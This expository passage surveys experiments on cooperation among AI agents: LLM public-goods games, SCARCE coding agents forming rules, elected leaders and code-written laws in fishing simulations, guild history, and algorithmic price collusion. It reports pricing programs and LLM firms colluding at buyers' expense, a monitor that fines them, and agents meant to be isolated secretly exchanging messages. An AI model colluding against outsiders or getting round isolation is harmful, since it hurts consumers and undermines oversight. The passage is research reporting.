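Agents can learn to punish without any bonus for doing so when they benefit from it themselves. The agents that guarded apple patches in Pérolat and colleagues' experiment drove others away because they could then eat the apples. It is much harder for agents to learn to punish when doing so lowers their own reward and the benefit goes to everyone.

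### Language models offered the same choice as people

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted Gürerk and colleagues' experiment for language-model agents. Seven copies of a model played for 15 rounds, and at the start of each round, each copy chose to join a group with sanctions or one without. Members of the group with sanctions could spend up to 20 additional tokens on punishing or rewarding one another. Each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from the target, and each token spent on a reward gave the target 1.

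The models they tested are now old. They ran the experiment between January and March 2025, with GPT-4o and other models of its generation and with OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Free riders here are agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer:

| | Average contribution, out of 20 | Chose sanctions | Free riders | Punishments per reward | Tokens earned per round |
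|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Gürerk and colleagues) | 18.3 | 92.9% | Near 0% by the end | 1.66 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
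| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

The human figure for choosing sanctions comes from the final rounds, while the models' figures cover the whole game, so the comparison is somewhat biased in people's favor.

The reasoning models contributed less than the others, but they did not all free-ride. At medium reasoning, o3-mini always joined the group with sanctions and never free-rode, though it contributed only about half its tokens. The researchers could afford only one run each of o1-preview and o3-mini at high reasoning, and five of every other model, so the best evidence of free riding comes from o1-mini, whose groups gradually abandoned sanctions and stopped contributing.

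One of o1-mini's explanations was that the group without sanctions could not enforce cooperation, so contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. That is correct within that group. But an agent earns 40 tokens a round if everyone free-rides and 52 if everyone contributes, so o1-mini had reason to consider whether it would do better in the group with sanctions, which Gürerk and colleagues' participants joined.

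The researchers deliberately left any goal out of the instructions, so each model had to guess whether it was supposed to maximise its own tokens. The difference between the two kinds of model may partly reflect different guesses, and the experiment cannot separate this effect from a difference in how well they reason about cooperation.

People punished more often than they rewarded, but every model rewarded more often than it punished, and GPT-4o hardly punished at all. A token spent on a reward goes to another player, so the group's total stays the same, while each token spent on punishment reduces the total by four. This may be why GPT-4o earned more than Llama despite contributing less. At high reasoning, o3-mini punished almost as often as it rewarded and earned 37 tokens a round, less than if everyone had free-ridden and nobody had punished. Ostrom's laboratory groups also ended up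 worse off when they had fines but could not talk.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues question whether models that mostly hand out rewards understand deterrence. Their experiment can't settle this, because most of those models had no free riders to deter. The experiment also made second-order free riding hard to remedy. Agents could not talk, so they had no direct way to arrange to punish together, and they had new identifiers every round, so nobody could later single out an agent that had left the punishing to others.

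Models did not have to give up any payoff to enforce the contracts they accepted in CoopEval, whereas an agent in the game with sanctions had to spend its own tokens to punish others. A self-interested model therefore has good reason to accept such contracts but leave punishment to other agents.

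## Rules that language-model agents make for themselves

When agents pay to punish one another or accept a contract, they use tools that a researcher designed. Three studies from 2026 left more of the rule-making to language-model agents. In one, coding agents that shared a computer developed rules without being asked. In the other two, agents elected leaders or wrote laws in computer code.

### Five coding agents and one machine

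In SCARCE, Kumar and colleagues gave each of five agents a different program to rebuild. An agent received the working program and its documentation but not the source code, so it had to run the program to find out what it did. It also had to compile and test its own version. The agents did all of this on one shared machine that served one agent at a time. Each agent had 25 minutes per task and worked through up to four tasks in a row.

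An agent could ask for up to five minutes on the machine, and the waiting agents then negotiated their order. Each declared the place it wanted in the queue, the time it needed and the price it would pay from a budget of 1,000 credits, which the researchers renewed for every task. The agents could exchange private messages, and then each cast a ballot ranking everyone. Waiting in the queue used up an agent's 25 minutes, but negotiating did not.

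The researchers told the agents to rank one another mainly by price, but the ballots decided the order, so agents could agree to depart from price. Kumar and colleagues count a lasting rule as an institution if the agents devised it themselves. The table gives the percentage of negotiating rounds in which some common behaviours appeared during one task. Reciprocity here means giving way in return for a later favour. The last column shows a standard scheduling convention, which the researchers do not count as an institution.

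| Model | Reciprocity | Forming coalitions | Concern for reputation | Making rules | Shortest job first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 19 | 14 | 30 | 19 | 44 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | 18 | 27 | 6 | 5 | 26 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21 | 16 | 1 | 5 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 29 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

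The first four models, all large and recent, regularly made deals with particular partners, while the other four almost never did. Kimi K2.6 was also large, but K3, which came out about three months later and is more than twice the size, behaved very differently. GPT-5.6 Luna was recent but built for low cost, and it made no such deals even with more reasoning.

All eight models used the shortest-job rule. If one agent needs the machine for one minute and another for four, letting the short job go first cuts the wait from four minutes to one. Programmers have used this rule for decades, so the models did not need to invent it.

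Kumar and colleagues used language models to classify the agents' behaviour. They built the list of behaviours by giving a language model the agents' records and literature on economics and game theory, then pruned the list by hand. They were therefore looking for coalitions and reputations from the start, and the percentages partly measure how often agents talked in those terms.

### What the agents agreed on

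The published conversations are more convincing than the percentages. In one GLM-5.3 run, two agents bid the same amount for the same place in the queue. One gave way in exchange for a promise of support at their next exact tie. They tied again in the following round, at 350 credits each for four minutes. The agent that owed the favour initially argued that it should go ahead anyway, but then kept its promise and gave way. Another agent wrote that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment" when explaining why it was honouring a deal.

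Some rules applied to everyone. By the 28th round of a Kimi K3 run, the agents were settling ties by a series of tests that one of them traced back to the second round. The shorter job went first. If that didn't settle it, the agent with less time left went first, and seniority counted only when everything else was equal. When two agents had each bid 1,000 credits, one offered the other first place on grounds of seniority. The other followed the group's rule against its own immediate interest and declined, because the tests that ranked above seniority put the agent making the offer first.

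Although the agents had instructions to keep their remaining time private, they disclosed it. A rule that favours urgent jobs needs this information, but it also gives every agent a reason to exaggerate its urgency, and the others had no way to check its claims.

These agreements do well on the origin test. Kumar and colleagues supplied the auction, the ballots and the private messages. They also told agents that the same group might negotiate many times, and advised them to study past rounds for arguments that had persuaded others. But the researchers did not suggest taking turns or settling ties by a fixed series of tests. Both practices no doubt appear in the models' training data, so the agents probably adapted these rules from human practice.

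In runs where agents could change their bids during a negotiation, the share of activity that involved making or citing rules rose from 33 per cent in the first task to 73 per cent in the third. Where bids were fixed, it fell from 48 to 37 per cent. Kumar and colleagues suggest that repeated bargaining became burdensome, so agents fell back on rules they had already agreed.

### Memory and decay

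Kumar and colleagues also ran GLM-5.3 without memory of earlier rounds. The share of rounds in which agents formed coalitions fell from 27 per cent to zero, and reciprocity fell from 18 per cent to zero. Loyalty to coalitions and concern for reputation also disappeared. The theory of repeated games would predict this, since a promise has little value among agents that will not remember it.

However, some of the drop follows from the experiment's instructions. The researchers told agents without a history not to act as though anyone had said anything before, so these agents could not return a favour. Because they could still propose a deal for the future, the fall in new coalitions is the better evidence.

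Even with memory, agents made fewer deals and bid more as a run went on. Between the first and last quarters of a run, the median winning bid rose from 350 to 625 credits with GLM-5.3 and from 300 to 875 with Kimi K3. The rules therefore pass the persistence test over a few rounds, and in one case over more than twenty, but many did not last a whole run.

The experiment itself may have sped up this decay. After each task, the agents wrote reports that encouraged them to drop any strategy that had not completed the task. No model completed a program in the first task, so every strategy would have looked like a failure. One agent wrote to another that, according to both their reports, "rotation deals and late positions" had ruined their deadlines.

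It is also unclear whether the rules helped. In one GLM-5.2 run, the highest bidder gave up first place to an agent that needed 175 seconds and had 0.7 seconds to spare. The highest bidder could wait that long and still have time for its own turn. But the concession saved that agent's turn at the expense of a third agent, which also needed to go first and could no longer fit its turn in by the time the machine was free again. Kumar and colleagues measured how removing memory affected the agents' conduct, not their programs, so the test does not show whether such rules led to more progress overall.

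They did not test the consequences of breaking a deal either. An agent could easily punish a defector by ranking it last on a ballot, so an experimenter could plant an agent that breaks its promises and see whether the others rank it last. Kumar and colleagues cite an incident outside the laboratory, in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages and developed their own conventions for managing shared files.

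### Leaders chosen by vote

Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) measured whether a group gained from its arrangements in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*. They added elections to GovSim, a simulated fishery in which most models from 2024 depleted the stock. Groups of eight or twenty agents fished for up to six cycles. At the start of each cycle, four candidates proposed plans and the other agents elected one of them. Every agent then decided privately how much to catch, and the group discussed the results.

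The researchers gave the candidates different characters, from altruistic to competitive, and gave the voters neutral ones. Across three models, all from 2024 or 2025, groups with elected leaders caught 55.4 per cent more fish in total than leaderless groups and lasted 128.6 per cent longer. The results for groups of eight GPT-4o agents with instructions to be truthful show where the gain came from:

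| Leader | Total catch | Cycles survived, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 |
| Elected | 179 | 4.5 |
| Appointed, prosocial | 221 | 5.8 |
| Appointed, altruistic | 182 | 5.2 |
| Appointed, individualistic | 165 | 3.2 |
| Appointed, competitive | 101 | 1.1 |

Across all the experiments, groups with elected leaders caught 16.7 per cent more in total than groups with appointed ones. Elections helped mainly by usually keeping the two selfish characters out of office, whereas the average for appointed leaders includes them. Competitive candidates often received no votes. When the researchers appointed prosocial leaders, who cared about the group's total catch, those leaders did better than elected leaders did on average.

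Part of the gain over leaderless groups may have come from the candidates' own fishing. In the groups of eight, half the agents were candidates, and the altruistic ones caught much less than their share whether or not they won. Leaderless groups had no such agents. This objection applies less to the result for an appointed prosocial leader, because only one agent in the group had a special character.

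This study is almost the reverse of SCARCE. It includes a removal test, in which groups did far worse without leaders, but the researchers supplied the elections and the candidates' characters, so the agents decided only the content of each plan. The elections persisted because the program held one every cycle. Agents did not have to follow the winning plan, and an ordinary agent that overfished faced no set penalty, though a leader who misled the group risked criticism and defeat at the next election. Faulkner and colleagues leave the enforcement of group rules to future work.

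### Laws written as code

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, made the agents' decisions binding. In GovSim-SelfGovern, five agents shared a lake for up to twelve rounds, and each needed seven fish a round to survive. After fishing and talking, any agent could propose a law as Python code. A law could limit catches, fine agents that exceeded the limit, move fish between agents and a common treasury, or remove an agent from the game.

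The software tested each proposal on a copy of the game. If the law broke the basic rules, for example by creating fish out of nothing, its author could correct it twice. Voters then saw a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects. If a majority approved, the law ran automatically in every later round until the group repealed it.

Rehm ran each of eight models five times in every condition. A group succeeded if it lasted all twelve rounds without anyone starving, even if it deliberately removed members.

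| Lake | Sustainable catch per round, against a need of 35 | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds 100 fish throughout | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Shrinks to 65 | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Shrinks to 56 | 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Laws seemed to help when fish were plentiful, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the six such comparisons Rehm made (p = 0.035 before correction, 0.211 after). The effect also varied by model. With laws, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successes in five runs to four, while Mistral Small 4 fell from three to one. On the smallest lake, laws saved one group in forty.

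These groups had more power over their rules than the voters in Faulkner and colleagues' study had. Rehm supplied the voting procedure and a list of what a law could change, and the agents decided how to use them. But the software kept each law in force and carried it out without the agents having to contribute, as CoopEval's software did with contracts, so second-order free riding could not arise. On the removal test, the results with plentiful fish are encouraging but inconclusive, and those on the smaller lakes show hardly any benefit.

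### Why agents voted against removing a member

On the smallest lake, sharing a shortage equally does not work. Each agent needs at least seven fish to survive, so if five agents split 28, each gets 5.6 and all of them starve. In Valencia, by contrast, a drought might destroy only part of each farmer's crop. Four agents could live on 28 fish, so unless the group has a reserve, somebody has to leave or starve.

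Across the three lakes, 16.9 per cent of the laws that agents proposed had a preview listing at least one agent to be removed. Only 1.6 per cent of these laws passed, compared with 35.4 per cent of proposed catch limits. Agents almost never named anyone in the text of a removal law. They wrote, for example, that it applied to any agent that met some condition, and the preview then listed the agents that the law would remove.

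This made the proposals hard to pass. On the smallest lake, 91 of the 118 proposals to remove agents would have removed two or more. Agents on the list voted for removal 6 per cent of the time, and agents who would have stayed voted for it 18 per cent of the time. In the runs with ordinary reasoning, authors voted for their own proposals to remove agents 66 per cent of the time when the preview listed only other agents, but 19 per cent of the time when it listed the author.

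Only one law that named several agents passed on that lake under ordinary voting. It removed four of the five agents, including its author, and three of those four voted for it. The law was described as a fair lottery, but its code favoured agents that had spent less time in the game. If all five had been there from the start, they would have tied on this measure, and the survivor was probably the first agent on the list. The voters had seen only the law's summary and effects. This group was still the only one of forty to succeed.

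Rehm also had the models vote on a fixed removal law outside the game and varied the surrounding text. Under fatal scarcity, they voted for their own removal 34 per cent of the time. This rose to 91 per cent with a note that urged communal duty and promised that the group's survival would reward their sacrifice, and fell to 2.5 per cent with a note that put their own survival first. When an experimenter writes a note urging sacrifice, much of the agents' willingness to make it comes from the note.

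Across all levels of scarcity, a note that allowed removal only after a documented offence and a warning lowered approval for removing another agent by 28 percentage points, and a note that the removed agent would die lowered it by 10. The agent named in the law had committed no offence, so removing it was a way to ration fish rather than a punishment.

### Laws that take effect later

Some removal laws passed because they had no effect at first. For example, a law might suspend members only if the stock fell below a certain level. The preview then listed nobody for removal, so voters were more likely to approve the law.

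Rehm tested whether the delay itself made the difference by varying a law that one group had passed. When fish ran low, the law restricted catches and then suspended any agent that still couldn't feed itself. One version set the threshold so that the law would suspend an agent immediately, and the preview named that agent. Another would act only when the stock fell to ten fish. Approval was 8 per cent for the immediate version and 55 per cent for the delayed one.

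Two things had changed, since the delayed version also left out the name. A second set of votes separated them:

| | Acts at once | Acts in a later crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Preview doesn't name the agent | 15% | 55% |
| Preview names the agent | 9% | 33% |

Delay had a larger effect than naming, which mattered mostly when voters saw their own name. In the delayed version, naming the agent to be removed cut approval from 54 to 15 per cent when that agent was the voter, but only from 56 to 51 per cent when it was another agent.

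The voters had not simply missed what the law would do. In the first set of votes, two-thirds of those who saw a summary of the delayed law mentioned the removal in their explanations. When Rehm showed the full code instead of the summary, approval fell for both versions, but the delayed law still received 35 per cent, against 4 per cent for the other version. Voters may have doubted that the stock would ever fall to ten fish, or given less weight to a distant loss, but the votes do not show which.

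Removal laws that were easier to pass may have helped less. All seven groups that first removed a member within the first three rounds succeeded, compared with one of the six that first did so in the seventh round or later. The samples are small, and groups that acted early may have been healthier to begin with. But if a law removes an agent only once the lake is nearly empty, there may be too few fish left for the others. Agents enacted 66 delayed removal laws across all the conditions, but only 24 of these were in runs where anyone was later removed.

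### Longer reasoning, a single ruler and a reserve

Rehm tried three changes on the smallest lake, one of which was to have the models reason for longer before proposing and voting. Success rose from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent. Agents passed 62 per cent of proposals, up from 24 per cent, and all eleven successful groups removed members. In the separate votes on a fixed law, longer reasoning made the models more willing to remove an agent under fatal scarcity and slightly less willing when there was plenty, so they were responding to need. The reasoning models that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested had tended to contribute less than others. Longer reasoning did not help every model in Rehm's test either. Groups running Qwen 3.5 Flash lasted fewer than three rounds on average, down from more than ten.

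Letting one agent pass laws without a vote raised success only to 15 per cent, an increase that could be due to chance. Every removal law passed, so the vote was not the only obstacle. But single rulers passed about three laws per run, while groups with longer reasoning passed nearly eleven. Rehm points out that a ruler with longer reasoning would be a fairer test of whether the vote was the problem.

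The third change was to start the group with 100 fish in a treasury. This also raised success to 27.5 per cent, but this time ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members alive, and agents proposed far fewer removals. If the agents took half of the lake's capacity each round, Rehm's standard for a sustainable catch, they would catch about 380 fish over twelve rounds and need 420. The treasury could more than cover the shortfall of about 40. But the agents could use those fish only if they passed a law to share them, and they still had to avoid overfishing. In 29 of the 40 runs, they did not manage both.

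## Cooperation among members at outsiders' expense

Villagers who keep their lake from running out of fish can gain without harming anyone else, but sellers who cooperate to keep prices high gain at their customers' expense. Economists call this collusion, and they call a group of colluding sellers a cartel. Historians disagree about whether merchant guilds, which controlled trade in many European towns from the eleventh century, were mainly cartels. Researchers have found that some simple pricing programs learn to keep prices high without being told to.

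### What guilds did for members and to others

Ogilvie's *The Economics of Guilds* argues that guilds mainly enriched their members at other people's expense, though it accepts that some of what they did helped the wider public. A town or ruler gave a guild the exclusive right to practise a trade in some area. The guild then kept out newcomers, limited sales and set prices above the competitive level. The authorities also punished the guild's competitors, and in return the guild gave them a share of the proceeds.

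Most guilds refused Jews, migrants and anyone who could not afford the entrance fee, and few admitted women other than masters' widows. In sixteenth-century Paris, the grocers' guild charged a trained employee about nine years' wages to become a master. Ogilvie takes such fees as evidence that guild privileges had real effects, since people would hardly have paid so much for nothing. In 1711 the state of Württemberg closed a widow's village shop after the retailers' guild complained. A Bohemian court also punished customers, fining three villagers in 1662 for buying cheap clothes from tailors outside the guild.

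Greif, Milgrom and Weingast gave a more favourable account of merchant guilds in 1994, which Greif restates in *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*. It covers merchants abroad but not craft guilds like the tailors'. A ruler could promise foreign merchants safety and then rob them, or let his subjects do it. In about 1241, English merchants in Boston, England, beat and robbed a group of Flemings after one of the Flemings complained about an unpaid loan.

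A merchant could threaten to stay away, but one merchant's taxes mattered little to a ruler. Suppose a ruler collects 1 a year from each of 100 merchants, and δ is 0.8. One merchant's future taxes are worth 0.8/0.2, or 4, so the ruler gains by seizing goods worth 5 from him. If all 100 would leave in response, the ruler would lose future taxes worth 400 and would do better to keep his promise. Around 1050, the ruler of Sicily charged the Maghribi traders a tariff of 10 per cent, when the lawful rate was 5. They sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and after a year he gave way.

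Such an embargo is itself a social dilemma. Once most merchants have left, the few who still come are worth more to the ruler, so he has good reason to treat them well. Each merchant is therefore tempted to break the embargo. Greif concludes that merchants needed a guild that could call an embargo and punish members who ignored it.

### Telling protection from monopoly

A guild might need to exclude people for either purpose, so exclusion alone does not show which one it serves. Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, reworked the embargo model and found that guilds had to be able to restrict membership but did not have to punish their own members.

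Dessí and Ogilvie's *Social Capital and Collusion* offers evidence that better distinguishes the two accounts. Most merchant guilds were associations of local traders with privileges from their own rulers, so they had no foreign ruler to restrain. Guilds also made trade less safe by fighting one another over privileges. Most guilds abroad shared a trading centre with about half a dozen others, which were often rivals and unlikely to join a boycott. Guilds everywhere gave rulers money, loans or military help in return for the right to exclude competitors.

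Greif thinks the cartel theory doesn't explain why a powerful ruler would help foreign merchants organise against him. Dessí and Ogilvie answer that guilds made it easier for rulers to raise tax revenue. A tax collector knew more than the ruler about local trade and could keep much of the proceeds, but he seldom had enough capital to pay the ruler in advance. A guild, by contrast, could pay the ruler a fixed sum. They add that a local guild's growing power could lead a ruler to support foreign guilds as well, often against the local guild's wishes.

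This evidence is strong against the idea that merchant guilds in general arose to protect traders abroad. It is weaker against the claim that some guilds did protect them, and Greif presents his theory as complementary to the view that guilds redistributed wealth at home. The most useful evidence would be prices and quantities before and after a guild gained or lost its privileges. Guilds that mainly made trade safer should have brought in more goods at lower prices, while guilds that mainly kept out rivals should have made goods scarcer and more expensive. It would also help to know whether merchants without a guild could trade safely in the same port. Amsterdam barred merchant guilds and was Europe's greatest trading city, but that was after 1500, when merchants may have had other protection.

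### Two pricing programs

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied the same kind of problem with reward-trained agents. In their main experiment, two programs each sold a similar product that cost 1 to make. Each period, both chose a price from a list of fifteen between 1.43 and 1.97. The share of potential buyers who bought from seller 1 was

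e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and the final 1 stands for buying nothing. With 100 potential buyers, two of the fifteen prices give these profits, A's first:

| | B charges 1.93 | B charges 1.66 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges 1.93** | 34, 34 | 20, 41 |
| **A charges 1.66** | 41, 20 | 29, 29 |

The sellers face a prisoner's dilemma. With the full range of prices available, sellers who cared only about the present would undercut each other until both charged about 1.47, the competitive price in this model. A single owner of both products would charge about 1.92. Two sellers using the "grim" strategy could sustain that price if δ were at least about 0.4, and Calvano and colleagues set δ at 0.95.

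The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each kept a table of 3,375 entries, one for every price it could charge after every pair of prices in the previous period. Each entry estimated the present and future profit from that choice. After each period, the program moved the entry it had just used towards the profit it had earned plus 0.95 times the best entry for the new situation. It chose prices at random at first and gradually came to rely on its table. The researchers ran 1,000 pairs of programs, each until neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

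On average, the pairs earned 85 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would have brought. Groups of three sellers earned 64 per cent, and groups of four earned 56 per cent. When the researchers lowered δ to 0.35, the figure fell to 16 per cent, and up to 12 points of that could come from rounding to the available prices. Programs that could not remember past prices, and so could not respond to a price cut, also priced almost competitively.

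To find out what kept prices up, Calvano and colleagues stopped the learning and forced one program to cut its price for a single period. If both had been charging 1.78, the other program cut its own price to about 1.54 in response. Both then raised their prices step by step, and in most cases they returned to their original prices after five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the discounted profit of the program that made it by 3 or 4 per cent on average, and was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

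The most common price among pairs of sellers that settled on a single price was 1.78, which is 21 per cent above the competitive price. At that price, 83 in 100 buyers bought instead of 94. The demand formula implies that the higher price gained the two sellers together about 20 per period and lost buyers about 27.

The experimenters supplied very little of this arrangement. The programs had a list of prices to choose from, a record of the most recent prices and a reward for profit. They had no beam for punishing others, no label for cheats and no move called "cooperate". Cutting prices was both the way to cheat and the way to respond to cheating. The experiment is therefore one of the clearest cases of reward-trained agents finding cooperation that holds without an outside enforcer.

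### Whether the threat holds prices up

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) disputes how firmly this holds. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market and got the same high prices and the same response to a forced price cut. But when they forced one program to raise its price, the other usually cut its price just as it had after a forced cut. In nine pairs out of ten, the two strategies led back to the same prices from any starting point, so the return to high prices did not show that the programs were responding to cheating.

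They also calculated the most profitable way to play against each program's fixed strategy. A single price cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues had found, but the best long-run plan raised profit by 17.5 per cent on average. In every pair but one, at least one program could gain by changing its strategy. The prices lasted largely because the programs had stopped experimenting and never discovered the better plan. In five further pairs, whose training followed the original study more closely, the average gain was still 10.4 per cent.

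Calvano and colleagues reported that in about half of their pairs, both programs were playing best replies. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the two results are compatible, because Calvano and colleagues checked for a single profitable change at the prices actually reached, whereas their own test allowed a sequence of changes. By the stricter standard, most of these pairs had not reached an equilibrium. Their cooperation could deter a simple price cut, but a rival with a more sophisticated strategy could have exploited it.

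The programs also did not learn a rule that they could use with other partners. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from different runs without letting them learn further, the average price fell from 67 per cent to 13 per cent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Each program had adapted only to its own partner, whereas a Maghribi merchant could expect other members to know what counted as cheating.

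### Slow learning and simple markets

Calvano and colleagues' programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods or more to settle. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) compares this with a market where prices change about once an hour and a million periods would take 114 years. Firms could train their programs in simulations first, but the programs would still meet unfamiliar rivals. When Calvano and colleagues tested their programs with new partners, the extra profit fell from 85 to about 20 per cent, although the programs recovered much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time.

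Faster learning may remove part of this objection. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* reports that in some runs more advanced algorithms learned to collude much sooner, and each program's strategy was a best reply to the other's. That would also resolve the doubt about equilibrium for at least those runs, but they took place in the same simplified market.

In real markets, demand changes more and sellers are more varied. When a competitor entered and left at random, the programs' extra profit fell below 60 per cent, and price cuts were often profitable. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) notes some signs of collusion by algorithms in real markets, but finds that researchers still disagree about how large a threat self-learning programs pose.

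### Fining language-model firms

Language-model agents can also divide a market without exchanging messages. In a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, two firms decided how much of two goods to produce, and each could make one more cheaply. Each soon specialised, often producing about 80 units of its cheaper good and 5 of the other.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) used this market to test whether rules could prevent such specialisation. The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, and each pair used either the same model or two different ones. Some firms had no rules, some had instructions that banned collusion, and others were monitored by a program that checked the market for signs of collusion. The program first issued a warning, then fined the firm 35, 75 or 100 per cent of the round's profit, and could finally suspend it. Firms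 that corrected their behaviour could earn credits to reduce their fines.

The researchers rated collusion by how far the firms specialised and how concentrated each market became, compared with competing firms. Each row covers 90 runs:

| Rules | Strong or severe collusion | Severe collusion | Average total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1% | 50.0% | 79,829 |
| Written ban | 68.9% | 44.4% | 76,711 |
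| Enforced rules | 24.4% | 5.6% | 66,815 |

The ban had little effect, and GPT-5 Mini pairs colluded more with it than without it. Enforcement worked much better, as expected from a simple calculation. Collusion is no longer profitable once the chance of detection times the penalty at least equals the gain. If a firm gains 20 by colluding and the chance of detection is one half, the penalty must be at least 40. Still, the threat alone was seldom enough, since the program had to warn or punish a firm in 81 of the 90 runs. It issued 427 fines.

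Whether buyers gained is less clear. The program penalised specialisation and concentration, the same outcomes the researchers measured, and lower profits partly reflect the fines. Dividing a market also does not always raise its prices. With the demand and costs of Lin and colleagues' experiment, if the firms competed, one would make about 47 units of each good and the other about 27, at a price of 63. If they make 80 and 5 instead, total output is higher and the price falls to 57.5. To show that the rules helped buyers, the researchers would need to compare prices and quantities as well.

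### The same conditions for a coalition and a cartel

Both a cartel that keeps prices high and a coalition that keeps agents honest need members to know what other members did and to value future dealings more than a quick gain. Public prices help buyers compare sellers, but they also help cartel members notice when one of them cuts its price.

The condition for cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma includes only the players' own payoffs, so buyers' losses cannot make collusion among sellers less stable unless the buyers can act on them. Boyd and Richerson's result that punishment can sustain almost any behaviour also applies to price-fixing. In SCARCE, a coalition that moved its members up the queue necessarily moved others down. An arrangement can therefore pass the tests of origin, persistence, consequences and removal and still do more harm than good.

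Letting every member vote would not stop members from cooperating at outsiders' expense. A guild might consult all its members about prices without consulting any customers. Ogilvie (2020), in *Thinking Carefully About Inclusiveness*, distinguishes the share of people who take part in running an institution from two other kinds of inclusiveness, which she calls corporative and societal.

Most of the experiments on cooperation among artificial agents had no outsiders who could lose. The fishing experiments included no buyers, so whatever helped the fishing group counted as a benefit. One of CoopEval's games gave its highest cooperation score when both players named the top price. If the players were sellers in a real market, that score would measure how well they had formed a cartel.

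## The argument that artificial agents would converge on such institutions

Boycotts, private courts and price cartels all depend on members comparing a gain now with what it would cost them later. Nothing in that comparison requires the members to be human, which is the main reason to expect artificial agents to arrive at similar institutions. But showing that an institution could last doesn't show that anyone will create it. The full argument needs five premises:

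1. Agents face the same problem as the merchants.
2. They can recognise and remember one another.
3. Learning or reasoning leads them to a workable institution.
4. Selection and imitation keep the institutions that work.
5. Nothing cheaper does the same job.

If any of these is false for a group of agents, the argument gives no reason to expect that group to develop such institutions.

### Whether agents have opposed interests

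Artificial agents can inherit conflicts of interest from the people they work for. Willis and colleagues give the example of many AI assistants sharing an online service that slows down if too many use it heavily. Each assistant serves its own user, doesn't know the others and can't negotiate with them. Programs collecting training data have already overloaded some small code-hosting sites and knocked them offline.

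Agents running the same model can still come into conflict when they act for different users. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote strategies for a public goods game, those for users who put the group first cooperated 68 per cent of the time, and those for selfish users 8 per cent, averaged over every possible sequence of the other players' moves.

One objection is that many agents are copies of one model working on a single task, so they have nothing to cheat each other over. Another is that developers train models to be helpful, so the models may cooperate even when it hurts them. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for the second objection. Six copies of a model each started with 40 units and could put 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120 units, an equal share of which was 20 each, they all lost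 their remaining units with a probability that the researchers varied.

When that probability was zero, contributing only wasted the player's units and helped nobody. Most models contributed anyway:

| Model | Average contribution at zero risk | The same, when told that only its own payoff mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 |
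| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 |

Adding one statement about the agent's goal stopped most of this generosity. People who send an agent to bargain for them have good reason to add such a statement, so training agents to be helpful probably won't prevent the merchants' problem by itself. The premise holds best where agents act for competing users and fails where they share one objective.

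### Names that an agent can abandon

Software can keep a complete record of an agent's dealings with little effort, which would have helped the Maghribi traders. Memory matters for artificial agents too, since Kumar and colleagues' coding agents stopped forming coalitions without it. But a record is useful only if it stays attached to the agent whose dealings it describes.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a large population whose members meet at random to play the parcel traders' game, with 1 subtracted from every payoff. Newcomers replace a fixed share of players after each round. If names are permanent, players can cooperate fully by punishing only those who broke the rules in the previous round. If players can change their names freely, a cheater can return as a newcomer and escape punishment.

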